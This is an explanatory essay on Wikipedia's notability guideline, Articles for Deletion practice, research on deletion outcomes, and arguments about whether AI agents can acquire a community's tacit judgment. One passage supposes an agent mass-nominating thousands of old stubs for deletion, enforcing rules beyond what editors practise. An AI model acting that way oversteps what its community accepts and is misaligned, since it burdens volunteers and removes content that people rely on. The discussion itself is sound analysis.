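# Can AI agents learn a community's unwritten inclusion norms? The case of Wikipedia notability

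## Notability, deletion discussions and unwritten norms

Notability is the test that editors of the English Wikipedia use to decide whether a subject should have its own article. Almost anyone with an account can add a page, so the volunteer editors spend a good deal of effort deciding which pages to remove. When they disagree, they debate the page for about a week in a public forum called Articles for Deletion (AfD). The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's editor-run newspaper, counted almost 22,000 of these discussions in 2021.

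Wikipedia's many written rules on notability settle the easy cases. In hard cases, editors rely on a sense of what the community accepts, which no rule page states in full. An AI system working on Wikipedia would need that sense too, and whether it could acquire it is an open question. Wikipedia is an unusually good place to study this because its deletion debates are public and numerous. Mayfield and Black (2019) collected more than 400,000 of them from 2005 to 2018 for *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*.

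### The notability guideline

The guideline dates from September 2006, but editors had already used versions of its central wording in criteria for particular kinds of subject. In the same year Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, responded to worries about biographies of living people by adding to a separate policy that Wikipedia is not a newspaper. He was unsure whether the community would accept the change, but within weeks other editors had refined it and added ways of judging whether a subject would matter in the long run. In the autumn of 2006 editors deleted many articles on webcomics, which infuriated some of the artists, and by 2007 the disputes had spread to articles on companies, places, websites and people.

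Wikipedia's notability guideline centers on one sentence, known as the general notability guideline. Editors presume that a topic suits its own article when it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Nearly every word in that phrase has its own explanation, and some of the explanations leave much more to judgment than others.

"Significant" is the vaguest of these terms. Coverage must treat the subject directly and in enough detail that an editor can write from it without adding original research, but the subject need not be the source's main topic. A book-length history of IBM is plainly significant coverage of the company, while a passing mention of a high-school jazz band, Three Blind Mice, in a newspaper article about Bill Clinton is plainly trivial. Most disputed subjects fall between these extremes, with coverage such as three paragraphs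 in a regional paper or half a page in a trade magazine. According to Wikipedia's essay on significant coverage, the guideline contains no technical definition of the term, and editors differ about how much detail is enough.

A "reliable" source has editorial integrity, which roughly means that somebody other than the writer takes responsibility for what it publishes. It can be in any language and any medium, online or offline. A national newspaper qualifies and a personal blog usually doesn't, but a Wikipedia editor has to know something about a small local news site before judging it.

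"Independent" rules out anything that the subject or its associates produced, such as advertisements, press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website. Whether a source is independent is often a plain matter of fact, but material that only appears independent is harder to judge.

Wikipedia's *notability quiz* is a training exercise about an invented company named Acme, in which each source has to pass every test by itself. A *New York Times* article is reliable and independent, but it mentions Acme in only one sentence. A profile on a Forbes blog goes into detail, but companies sponsor most such posts or supply the marketing material behind them, so it is neither independent nor reliable. A technology blog's review fails because the blogger published it without an editor and may have taken money for it. The draft article therefore does not show that Acme is notable, though better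 sources might exist. An editor who knew only the sentence from the guideline could easily misjudge the Forbes profile, because the right answer depends on knowing how such profiles are produced.

There is also no fixed minimum number of sources, but editors generally expect more than one and usually count several pieces by the same author or organisation as one. They prefer secondary sources, meaning accounts by people at some distance from the events. A short burst of news coverage may not be enough, however many reports it contains.

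The word "presume" means that passing the test creates an assumption in favour of an article, not a guarantee. Editors may still decide that a passage in a larger article would serve readers better. Good writing doesn't protect an article, because notability depends on the subject and not on the page about it. According to The Signpost, editors in October 2021 merged the article "Lewis (baseball)" into one on the 1890 season of the Buffalo Bisons. "Lewis" was a featured article, the rank editors reserve for their best work, and had appeared on Wikipedia's front page months before.

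The same principle protects bad articles. A subject is notable if good sources exist somewhere, even if nobody has cited them. But once an editor has challenged an article, merely asserting that sources must exist seldom persuades anyone.

Editors give a reason for each requirement, and the reasons help in borderline cases. They require significant coverage so that they can write a whole article rather than half a paragraph. They require reliable sources to keep out gossip and hoaxes, independent sources to keep out advertising, and several sources so that one author's opinion doesn't become the article. An editor who is unsure whether three paragraphs of coverage are "significant" can ask the better question of whether anyone could write a fair article from them, though answering it still takes judgment.

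Some kinds of subject have additional tests, called subject-specific notability guidelines. These mostly list checkable facts which suggest that good sources probably exist, and a topic that meets one of them is presumed notable, just as if it had met the general guideline. The guideline for companies is particularly strict about coverage, while those for academics and geographic features work on entirely different principles from the general guideline.

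These pages also differ in rank. Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines defines a policy as a standard that all users should normally follow, and a guideline as a best practice that allows occasional exceptions. An essay is advice from one or more editors and needs no approval. Notability is a guideline, but Wikipedia's deletion policy makes failing the relevant notability guideline a ground for deletion.

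In deletion discussions, editors cite pages by shortcuts such as WP:NOT, which look the same whether they lead to a policy or to one person's essay. Mayfield and Black's list of pages that editors often cite at AfD contains 37 policies, 44 guidelines and 71 essays, with 2,111 shortcuts leading to them or to their sections. A page's rank can also change. "Ignore all rules" is now a policy, but an early version of Wikipedia's policies and guidelines page included it as a suggestion from participants, with the label "controversial".

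### How a deletion discussion runs

AfD handles contested deletions, and by June 2026 it also took proposals to merge articles. Simpler cases don't need a discussion there. Administrators, editors to whom the community has given extra powers, can delete vandalism and blatant advertising on sight. Editors can also propose uncontroversial deletions, which go ahead if nobody objects within seven days.

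Under the instructions on Wikipedia's Articles for deletion page, an editor should consider whether ordinary editing could fix an article before nominating it for deletion. If the concern is notability, the editor should also look for sources, at minimum through an ordinary Google search, Google Books and Google News. If the editor finds adequate sources, their absence from the article is not a reason to delete it. Otherwise, the editor writes a short statement of reasons and opens a discussion on a separate page.

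Mayfield and Black quote from a deletion discussion about the article "Missed Call", which covers calls that the caller deliberately cuts off before anyone answers, often as a free signal. The nominator wrote that the article seemed to fail WP:NOT, that it was "essentially social commentary", and that its major assertions had no references.

Even this short complaint needs interpretation. WP:NOT is the shortcut for Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not, which has many clauses. Mayfield and Black take the nominator to mean the clause that Wikipedia is not a dictionary, but the remark about social commentary would fit the clause against publishing original thought at least as well. The nominator did not specify a clause, and the other participants evidently did not need one specified.

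Other editors then gave their views. Anyone may do so, including the article's author, and by custom each participant states a preference in bold, followed by a reason. Editors call these preferences votes, though with some unease because they are not binding. One participant voted Delete: "Just a junk article, not notable." Another voted Keep and said they had added enough links "to merit inclusion". They argued that missed calls were a business and revenue problem as well as a social habit, and asked the others to look at the article again.

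The Delete vote gives a verdict without evidence, which is close to what Wikipedia's essay on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions advises against. More usefully, the Keep voter changed the article during the discussion. Editors are allowed to do this, and experienced participants come back to check whether new facts should change their view. But the Keep voter expected colleagues to see why the links were enough, and did not explain this or say whether the sources behind them were independent and detailed.

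After at least seven days, a closer reads the discussion and declares the outcome. The closer is an administrator who took no part or, in some circumstances, another experienced editor. The closer is supposed to give reasons and evidence far more weight than preferences, and may disregard a vote without a reason. In practice, Mayfield and Black note, administrators rarely go against the majority. The discussion of "Missed Call" drew eight votes and thirteen comments from ten people, and an administrator closed it as Keep. The new links may have decided the outcome, though the votes alone do not prove that they did.

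If the participants had stayed divided, the article would still have survived. Deletion requires rough consensus, which is less than unanimity but more than a bare preference. Without it, the closer records "no consensus" and the page stays. The closer can also extend a discussion that has drawn little comment, in the hope of a clearer result. Wikipedia's deletion policy makes an exception for little-known people who have asked for their biography to be deleted. In those cases, the closer may delete the article unless editors clearly agree to keep it.

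Someone who thinks the closer got it wrong should first ask the closer to reconsider, and may then appeal to deletion review. Other editors debate for at least seven days whether to endorse the decision, overturn it or send the article back for a fresh discussion. Under the instructions on Wikipedia's deletion review page, participants correct errors of process but do not reconsider whether the subject deserves an article unless significant new information has come to light. If they cannot agree, the original decision generally stands.

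The result of a deletion discussion is not permanent. An editor may nominate a surviving article again after a reasonable interval, or rewrite a deleted one if the new version overcomes the old objections. Past discussions stay on file as non-binding precedents.

### Deletionists and inclusionists

Editors have long disagreed about how generously to apply these rules, with deletionists favouring strict standards and inclusionists favouring looser ones. These positions are the ends of a spectrum, and since 2004 a group of "mergists" has sought a compromise by folding minor subjects into larger articles.

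The best argument for deletionism is that every article needs somebody to watch it for vandalism, libel and advertising, and there are only so many volunteers. Where nobody independent has written about a subject at length, most of the material will come from the subject or its admirers, and careful editing cannot make it neutral. A company can write a flattering page in an afternoon and has a strong incentive to do so. Readers cannot easily tell a well-watched article from a neglected one, so the neglected ones damage trust in the rest.

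Inclusionists reply that Wikipedia is not paper, so one more article takes almost no resources, and readers who do not care about it will never see it. They add that articles often begin badly and improve, and that nobody can predict which obscure subject some reader will need. Wikipedia's essay on whether deletion helps proposes judging an article by whether it adds to readers' knowledge without misleading them. Inclusionists can also point out that deletion discourages the person who wrote the page and hides the text from everyone except administrators, so others can no longer improve it. The most extreme inclusionists would admit anything potentially valuable that editors can verify independently, which would leave little need for a separate notability test.

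Much of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether a thin article is more likely to be expanded or to deteriorate. The answer probably differs by subject. Stubs about start-ups attract many more advertisers than stubs about villages, which may be part of why the guideline for companies is so strict.

Both camps can see the same case as support for their view. In 2007 Wales created a very short article on Mzoli's, a restaurant in South Africa, and an administrator deleted it 22 minutes later. After a public row, many editors expanded the article and it stayed. Inclusionists thought the administrator had overstepped, while deletionists thought the system had worked because the pressure had made somebody show that the restaurant was notable.

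### Habits, standards and written rules

An unwritten norm is a standard that a community's members apply and enforce but that no rule page fully states. This definition distinguishes between what people regularly do, the standards they enforce, and the rules they have written down. On Wikipedia these three overlap a great deal, so they are easy to confuse.

A regularity is just a pattern. For example, experienced participants at AfD often write in shorthand because they have read the same arguments thousands of times, but nobody minds if a newcomer writes in full sentences.

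When a community enforces a standard, its members sanction people who depart from it. A sanction can be any response that marks the behaviour as unacceptable, such as a reverted edit, a vote that the closer disregards, a refusal to reply or, in serious cases, a block on editing. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, editors may also reprimand or sanction someone who violates the spirit of a rule without technically breaking it.

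New Wikipedia policies mostly document what experienced editors already do. In a 2025 version of the policy on policies and guidelines, editors went further and stated that the written pages are not the real policies, which are "behaviors practiced by most editors". This helps to explain why reading the pages may not be enough to learn the norms. The definition is a little too broad, because most regulars at AfD also use shorthand, which is not a policy. A behaviour counts as policy when editors hold one another to it.

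Articles on secondary schools show how hard the line can be to draw. Under the notability guideline, no subject is notable merely because it exists. Yet the editor Herostratus recounts in *Understanding SCHOOLOUTCOMES* that for years, high school articles nominated for deletion usually survived. Editors recorded the pattern on Wikipedia's page on common deletion outcomes, with a notice that the page is neither policy nor guideline and that past outcomes do not bind future ones. Participants in deletion discussions still cited the page as if the pattern were a rule.

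The community eventually debated the question at Wikipedia's policy village pump, a forum for discussing rules. In effect, editors were arguing about whether one of their own habits was a standard, and the closers' answer was mixed. They put citing the pattern on the list of arguments to avoid, but they also asked editors not to respond with a flood of deletion nominations and remarked that the debate did imply that schools were special.

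The threshold for "significant coverage" is a clearer example of an unwritten norm. Editors enforce the written requirement by deleting articles that fall short, but they have not written down how much coverage counts as significant. A newcomer can learn this only by watching which articles survive and which reasons editors accept.

An agent that learns by watching deletion discussions can see which patterns are common, but it can recognize a standard only when someone departs from it and others react. If it copied whatever was frequent at Articles for Deletion (AfD), it would learn both the notability threshold and the editors' shorthand without being able to tell which mattered.

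### Some terms from artificial intelligence

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. Large modern models can answer questions and write arguments in ordinary prose. Given a deletion discussion without its result, such a model can generate a prediction of the result.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment, now usually with a language model choosing each step. On Wikipedia, an agent could search for sources, rewrite an article or nominate it for deletion, and would then have to deal with other editors' responses.

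Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, such as thousands of closed discussions and their outcomes. It changes the model's internal numerical settings, so the effect lasts. Mayfield and Black chose not to fine-tune BERT, a language model whose training had already included Wikipedia's text. Instead, they trained a simpler statistical program on BERT's output.

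In a few-shot prompt, the user writes an instruction with some worked examples, such as five articles and what happened to each, and then asks about a sixth. The model is not trained further, so the examples help only while they remain in its context.

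## How deletion practice departs from the written notability rules

An agent that knew only Wikipedia's rule pages would do well when the written tests give a clear answer. Its errors would come mainly from reading the pages too literally. Under the deletion policy, for example, closers weigh arguments instead of counting votes, and a discussion without consensus leaves the article in place. An agent that relied on these two rules would often predict the wrong outcome.

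Mayfield and Black analysed 369,592 discussions that had at least one vote and a recorded outcome. Leaving ties aside, administrators followed the majority 94.8% of the time. This doesn't prove that closers simply count votes, since good arguments also win votes. The outcomes of tied votes are harder to reconcile with the policy. Ties occurred in 7.6% of discussions, and administrators chose Delete in about two thirds of them. The most likely explanation is that the nominator, who also wants the article deleted, usually doesn't cast a separate vote, so when the votes are tied, one more person favours deletion. An agent that applied the no-consensus rule to ties would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

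### Which citations go with winning votes

Editors cite rules far more than they used to. In Wikipedia's early years, votes at Articles for Deletion (AfD) outnumbered links to rule pages by more than ten to one, but by 2018 the two were nearly equal. Mayfield and Black checked how often votes citing each page matched the final outcome. Across all votes, 82.0% of Delete votes and 64.0% of Keep votes matched it.

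Keep voters did best when they cited narrow criteria for subjects such as astronomical objects, geographic landmarks and local high schools. Mayfield and Black explain that enthusiasts wrote these criteria for fields in which the average editor may not know what to include. In a discussion about a sparsely populated island in the Indian state of Kerala, an editor voted Keep two hours after the nomination. Others then argued for deletion. The first editor replied in detail, with more citations, including the guideline on geographic features, and the article stayed.

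In some sports, editors use narrow criteria to keep articles out. Delete votes that cited the pages on regional football leagues or martial arts were very often on the winning side. One of the five most consistent participants in the collection was on the winning side over 90% of the time. This editor usually joined debates early, gave a short reason and linked to exactly the right page. In one case that page was the criteria for badminton players, and the debate ended quickly.

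Votes that cited broader notability pages had lower success rates, closer to the average. An agent would not expect this from the written rules, which give a subject that meets the general notability guideline the same presumption as one that meets a subject-specific test. But the advantage of citing a narrower page may come from the article's subject rather than the citation. Xiao and colleagues, whose studies Mayfield and Black summarise, found that editors deleted biographies and articles on for-profit companies more often than other pages, and kept locations and events more often. Keep votes that cite a page on landmarks would therefore often succeed even if the citation had no influence.

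Earlier researchers disagreed about whether citing notability helps. Joyce, Pike and Butler found in a sample of 588 discussions that citing it was associated with winning votes. Xiao and colleagues found no significant relation between a discussion's outcome and its share of notability citations. Both findings could be right, because editors on both sides cite notability. Schneider, Passant and Decker, in *Deletion Discussions in Wikipedia* (2012), read all 72 discussions that editors had opened or extended on a single day in January 2011. Four themes (notability, sources, maintenance and bias) covered the arguments in 91% of comments, and editors could use the same theme to argue for keeping or deleting an article.

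Maintenance is the surprising item on that list because it mostly concerns faults in the page itself, which have no bearing on whether the subject is notable. Yet one of the 72 discussions was decided on maintenance alone. This didn't necessarily break the rules, since editors can delete an article for reasons other than notability, but an agent that had studied only the notability pages would not have expected it.

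A page may also be of very little use for predicting how a discussion will end, even if the votes that cite it usually succeed. Mayfield and Black measured how much each vote changed a statistical forecast of the outcome. They then compared the average change for each cited page with the success rate of the votes that cited it, and found almost no linear correlation (-0.04).

The snowball clause allows editors to cut a process short when a proposal doesn't have "a snowball's chance in hell" of success, so they cite it once the result is obvious. Votes that cited it succeeded more often than votes citing any other page, but they changed the forecast least. By contrast, when editors cited the policy on proposed deletion of biographies of living people early in Keep votes, the forecast moved from probable deletion to roughly even odds, but their votes were among the least successful in the collection.

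An agent that copied the citations of winning voters would learn to cite the snowball clause, but this would teach it nothing about which articles belong on Wikipedia.

### "Ignore all rules"

The policy "Ignore all rules" lets editors set a rule aside when it stops them from improving Wikipedia. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013) covered a conference paper whose title called this "officially sanctioned rule breaking". Because "Ignore all rules" is a policy, the highest rank a Wikipedia rule can have, an agent might take it for a strong argument.

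Editors seldom cite the policy at AfD, and those who do succeed less often than usual. Mayfield and Black found 1,361 citations in their whole collection. On average, they came in the 19th contribution to a discussion, in a period when most discussions drew only a handful of votes. Keep votes citing the policy succeeded 53.7% of the time, about ten points below the usual rate for Keep votes, and Delete votes citing it succeeded about twelve points less often than Delete votes usually did. The pages that editors cite even later include those on civility and personal attacks, so by that stage the participants have often stopped discussing the article.

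Joyce, Pike and Butler had analyzed 588 discussions and reached a different conclusion. According to Mayfield and Black, they found that citing "Ignore all rules" was associated with success for Keep votes but not for Delete votes. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, who wants the rule repealed, quotes an account in which citing it helped both. In that account, an article was also more likely to survive if a Keep voter cited the rule together with a notability page.

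The later result rests on far more evidence. At the rate Mayfield and Black observed, a random sample of 588 discussions would contain only two or three links to the policy, so Joyce, Pike and Butler either had very few cases or counted mentions that were not links. But the later figures don't show that citing the policy does any harm. Votes of every kind succeed less often when they come late, and an editor who is already losing has more reason to ask for an exception. A fairer test would compare these votes with others cast equally late in equally long discussions.

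### Secondary schools

High schools were among the subjects whose notability pages most helped Keep voters. Editors presumed by custom that high schools were notable, although no guideline included that presumption. Herostratus traces the custom to at least 2003, when Jimmy Wales wrote in an email that if someone wanted to write about their high school, "we should relax and accommodate them". By 2008, editors had written on a page about schools that high school articles nearly always survived AfD if somebody could verify them. They also recorded the pattern as a common outcome.

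The custom set a much lower bar than the general notability guideline, because a school only had to exist. An agent that knew only the guideline would have nominated many school articles for deletion and lost nearly every time. Herostratus searched old discussions and counted 18 in which the article survived before finding one that ended in deletion. That article, deleted in October 2016, was about a high school that did not exist yet. The sample was not random, and Herostratus compiled it to defend the custom, but even the editors who later ruled against citing the custom agreed that it described what usually happened.

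By then the custom was weakening, mainly for schools in South Asia. Several discussions had ended in deletion or without consensus, and in two of them, the person who closed the discussion recommended that the community settle the matter. On 8 January 2017 an editor opened a request for comment, a structured debate open to all editors, at Wikipedia's policy village pump. The question was whether to presume a secondary school notable once reliable, independent sources had verified that it existed.

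Supporters pointed to years of practice. They also argued that coverage of schools is often in local newspapers with no online archive, so editors who rely on web searches will find plenty about American schools and very little about equally important schools elsewhere. Opponents replied that most schools are unremarkable, that pupils vandalise the articles, and that private schools use them for advertising. One opponent proposed fixing the geographic bias by also deleting articles on Western schools that weren't notable. One supporter had "zero hope" that editors would ever apply a strict rule to schools in Australia, Britain or the United States, so the rule would mostly affect schools in poorer countries.

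By Herostratus's count, 49 participants were in favour and 46 were against. The closers put little weight on the numbers. They found the opponents' policy argument strong, dismissed the appeal to tradition, and accepted the points about print sources and geographic bias. They concluded that the community leaned against the presumption but had not reached a rough consensus, so the proposal failed.

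They then ruled that citing the recorded pattern at AfD was the circular argument that "We should keep this school because we always keep schools", and that future closers could disregard it. They also told editors to search harder than usual for sources on schools, including in some local print media, and to delete the article if a deep search found nothing. An agent that could search only the web could not fully follow this instruction.

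Herostratus denies that the community ever decided any of this. Only about 7 of 100 commenters had described the custom as circular, and all of them opposed the presumption anyway. Herostratus adds that the argument isn't really circular, because an editor who votes Keep on the grounds that such nominations always fail and waste everyone's time is giving a reason, though perhaps a poor one.

This objection is partly right. Past outcomes are good evidence of what a community will accept, so anyone predicting the next outcome should use them. But they don't show whether the practice is justified. An agent would therefore have to use the pattern of past outcomes to judge which nominations would fail, but give other reasons in its own votes.

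After the ruling, editors rewrote the entry on schools in Wikipedia's page on common deletion outcomes, which now states that secondary schools are not presumed notable simply because they exist. *WikiProject Schools/Article advice* warns that some people still cite the outcomes page to keep schools that don't appear to meet the requirements. In May 2024, a participant in one of the discussions collected at *WikiProject Deletion sorting/Education* cited the same page when voting to delete an article on an Indian art and design school, saying that it "fails WP:SCHOOLOUTCOMES". This is only one vote, but it shows that editors can use a well-known shortcut loosely.

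In their ruling, the closers placed the schools argument in Wikipedia's essay on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions. According to the notice at the top of that page, some essays reflect widespread norms and others only minority views. An agent that ranked pages by their formal status would therefore give the ruling very little weight, even though closers have express permission to act on it.

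### The sports guideline

For sports, editors changed the written guideline itself. Participants in the 2017 schools debate had already mentioned athletes as another group treated generously. Herostratus quotes a supporter who listed professional athletes with rivers and highways as inherently notable, and an opponent who listed sports biographies and schools as exceptions to the normal insistence on sources.

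From January to March 2022, Wikipedia editors held a request for comment on the sports notability guideline, then removed its criteria for some sports. As of June 2025, the guideline's basic criteria applied to people in any unlisted sport. These require significant coverage in multiple independent secondary sources, and an entry in a sports database doesn't count. An athlete in a sport whose criteria were removed can therefore no longer qualify through a fact about their career without such coverage.

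Whether an agent should trust the written guideline or past outcomes depends on which editors changed more recently, the guideline or their practice, and the agent would have to find that out for each subject. Before 2017, an agent predicting what would happen to a school article should have trusted past outcomes over the guideline. After March 2022, an agent judging an athlete in one of the removed sports should have trusted the guideline, because the past outcomes came from discussions under the old criteria. Mayfield and Black's sports results, which stop in 2018, also predate that change.

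### Four kinds of gap

The gaps between rule and practice have at least four sources: vague terms, local customs, conflicts between rules, and rules that editors don't apply.

An agent can't work out what vague terms such as "significant" require just by reading the rules carefully, and deletion discussions often don't make it clear either. Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, found that only 20% of comments in English deletion discussions from 2005 to 2022 explicitly mentioned a policy. They also took 100 comments that had cited a policy, removed the citation, and asked a person familiar with Wikipedia to identify which of 94 policies it had been. The annotator chose correctly 55% of the time. That is far better than chance, and some of the policies overlap, but even an informed reader often can't tell which written rule an editor had in mind.

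Editors still disagree about what the terms cover. In June 2025, on the talk page of Wikipedia's notability guideline, one editor proposed new wording on news stories that reproduce or closely paraphrase press releases. Another objected that press releases play a more complicated role. If Consumer Reports investigates the supermarket chain Kroger and sends its findings to journalists, the press release is still independent of Kroger, although it doesn't prove that Kroger is notable. An agent that discounted every story based on a press release would exclude some independent reporting as well as advertising.

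Editors follow many local customs, often very specific ones. According to Wikipedia's page on common deletion outcomes, they generally keep articles on legally recognised villages of any size and on any named ship that ever served in a navy, but not on most personal yachts. They usually keep articles on British motorways and delete or merge those on minor "B" roads. They tend to keep articles on mayors of regionally important cities, while mayors of small towns need some other claim to notability. Primary schools are usually covered in an article on their school district or town.

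An agent could memorise such a list and do quite well with it. Some of the customs also have a sensible basis. For example, a government record can settle whether a village is legally recognised. But the page is not binding, and the schools case shows how quickly editors can stop accepting an entry as a reason, so the agent would also need to know which entries they still accept.

In other cases, two written rules favor different outcomes. Under the notability guideline, a short burst of news coverage may not be enough for an article. But discussions about breaking news often end without consensus, and the deletion policy then keeps the article by default. Applying both rules therefore preserves many articles that the notability guideline alone might exclude. An agent could predict these outcomes only if it knew that editors tend to disagree about recent events.

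The general guideline can also conflict with the tests for particular subjects. During the schools debate at Wikipedia's policy village pump, one editor pointed out that Wikipedia keeps articles on nineteenth-century state legislators even when the only readily available source is the legislature's own records. Those records are hardly independent of the subject, so an agent that applied the general guideline alone would delete a class of articles that editors have chosen to keep.

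The last kind of gap arises when editors don't apply a written rule to large numbers of articles. In June 2022, in an arbitration workshop on conduct in deletion-related editing, one editor complained of tens or even hundreds of thousands of unexpanded stubs that were more than ten years old. Editors had long defended such pages by saying that someone would eventually improve them, but this editor thought they had already had enough time. Another participant agreed that many stubs should go but said that many others should stay, because a short article can have a notable subject. The figure was a rough guess, and nobody knows how many of those subjects would pass the notability test.

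A person with limited time leaves most of these pages alone. An agent could work through them in a few days and nominate every one that seemed to fail, with a correct citation each time. It would enforce the rule more consistently than any editor does, and would probably get into trouble for it. Even the closers who weakened the protection for schools didn't want a flood of nominations.

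## The argument that only members can learn unwritten judgment

An agent that had read every deletion discussion would know a great deal about what editors accept. According to one line of argument in philosophy and sociology, it still couldn't share their judgment, because only members of a community can learn how to apply its rules. The argument draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, on Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and on Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. None of them put it in exactly this form, but it has four steps:

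1. No rule states how to apply itself.
2. What competent members accept determines what counts as applying the rule correctly.
3. People acquire that competence only by taking part in the community.
4. A machine outside the community therefore cannot have it.

### Rules and the people who apply them

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding two. When asked to continue past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and believes this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may misread the explanation too. Wikipedia's editors have the same difficulty with "significant coverage", because any explanation of the term also needs interpreting.

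Wittgenstein's point applies to examples as well as rules. Any finite set of past deletion decisions fits many possible standards, which would lead to different decisions about the next article. But human learners also see only a finite set of decisions, and many of them learn to judge new articles as other editors do. Wittgenstein's point therefore explains why reading the guideline isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a machine is any worse off than a person.

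The claim that members' acceptance determines correctness is more controversial. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call it the sociological interpretation of Wittgenstein and acknowledge that only a minority of philosophers have accepted it. An obvious objection is that a whole community can be wrong, as when everyone at a table adds up the bill and gets the same wrong total.

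This objection is stronger for arithmetic than for notability. Nothing outside Wikipedia makes three paragraphs of coverage "significant", so it is hard to see how all competent editors could be wrong about that. They can still be wrong about facts, for example if they all believe a magazine profile is independent when the company paid for it.

Accepting the claim also makes the conclusion harder to reach. If the correct verdict on a borderline subject is the one competent editors would accept, then an agent that reliably predicted their verdicts would be reliably correct, however it had learned to do so. Anyone who wants to exclude the agent must show that an outsider couldn't keep predicting their verdicts reliably, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that competence comes only from taking part.

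### What people know but cannot state

Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know more than they can put into words. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies this to the laboratory, where an experienced researcher can recognise that a result looks too clean without being able to explain fully why. One of Polanyi's examples was recognising a face. Software can now do that after training on photographs, although nobody wrote down the rule. Machines can therefore learn from examples at least some of what people cannot put into words.

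Collins further divides tacit knowledge, and one kind is unstated only because nobody has stated it yet. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe physicists who built an early type of laser from circuit diagrams and naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting lead too long, so the laser didn't work. Physicists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, often without knowing why it helped. The explanation later appeared in the literature.

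Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and Collins thinks individuals acquire it only by living among the group's members. His main example is knowing what to ignore. He once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another.

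Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. But there is plenty of written evidence about an author's record and a journal's citations. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They object that a statistical filter would also screen out every radical new idea, whereas physicists will briefly consider even a wild idea if they respect the person behind it. This is a real difference, but the physicists also ignored the paper, and two of them admitted that they could be missing something important.

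### Passing as a member without practising

Some of the best evidence against a strict reading of "taking part" comes from Collins himself. In the late 1990s, he noticed that he could hold technical conversations with gravitational-wave physicists, although he couldn't do their calculations or build their equipment. He called this ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans argue that a community needs its practices to develop a language, but an individual can come to understand those practices through the language alone.

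They test this with the Imitation Game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends typed questions to two hidden people and has to work out which one is also a member and which is only pretending to be.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tried the game with colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people hear others talk about red and green all their lives, so they ought to be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges couldn't tell the difference. People with normal vision spend much less time among the colour-blind, and *Expert opinions* (Reisz, 2007) reports that they seemed to be worse at pretending to be colour-blind. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note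 without hearing a reference note, made a useful comparison because people who lack it seldom hear those who have it talk among themselves. Judges were better at catching people who pretended to have perfect pitch.

Later games had a similar result, with blind players imitating sighted people better than sighted players imitated blind people. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out that some players in those games took several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. In the paper's own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once while imitating the other group. Separate judges then read the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues found evidence that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge by spending time with it.

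Collins took the test himself, posing as a physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes the first round, in which a gravitational-wave physicist asked him and another physicist in the field seven questions. Nine more physicists read the unsigned answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. It helped him that the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

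The second round, in 2015, had eight questions and more kinds of participant. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Three fellow specialists averaged 27, Collins scored 25, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. Two other social scientists, without that background, also marked the answers and gave every group between 17 and 20. They could not tell who knew the subject, which is a good reason to have experienced editors assess an agent's arguments about notability.

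Collins had been away from the field for several years by then. He thought the physicists had given the wrong reason for building detectors underground, but his own answer was ten years out of date. A language model that stopped learning when its training ended would make the same kind of mistake about a community whose standards had since changed.

These tests involved few people, and Collins is a very unusual sociologist. Still, they make it hard to argue that only practitioners can acquire a community's judgment. They leave open the narrower claim that an outsider needs long conversation with the members and cannot learn that judgment by reading. Collins and Evans's classification of expertise, summarised in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), ranks knowledge gained from a field's literature below interactional expertise, because the reader may not know what matters to the field.

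Their colleague Martin Weinel gives the example of Thabo Mbeki in an abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page. As president of South Africa, Mbeki read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. The papers existed, but Mbeki mistook a few mavericks for one side of a serious scientific controversy, and tens of thousands of babies suffered as a result.

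### Collins and his critics on language models

The philosopher Evan Selinger once challenged Collins to show how anything without a body could become fluent in a language. Language models have since become fluent, which supports Collins's view that fluency doesn't depend on bodily practice. But he doesn't accept that they have been through anything equivalent to socialisation. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that they come closer to it than any earlier kind of AI. He objects that they learn from the internet, where the views of cranks appear alongside those of experts, while families and research groups carefully restrict what a newcomer hears.

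Collins and Thorne tried to expose the difference with a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tested in April 2025 recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did.

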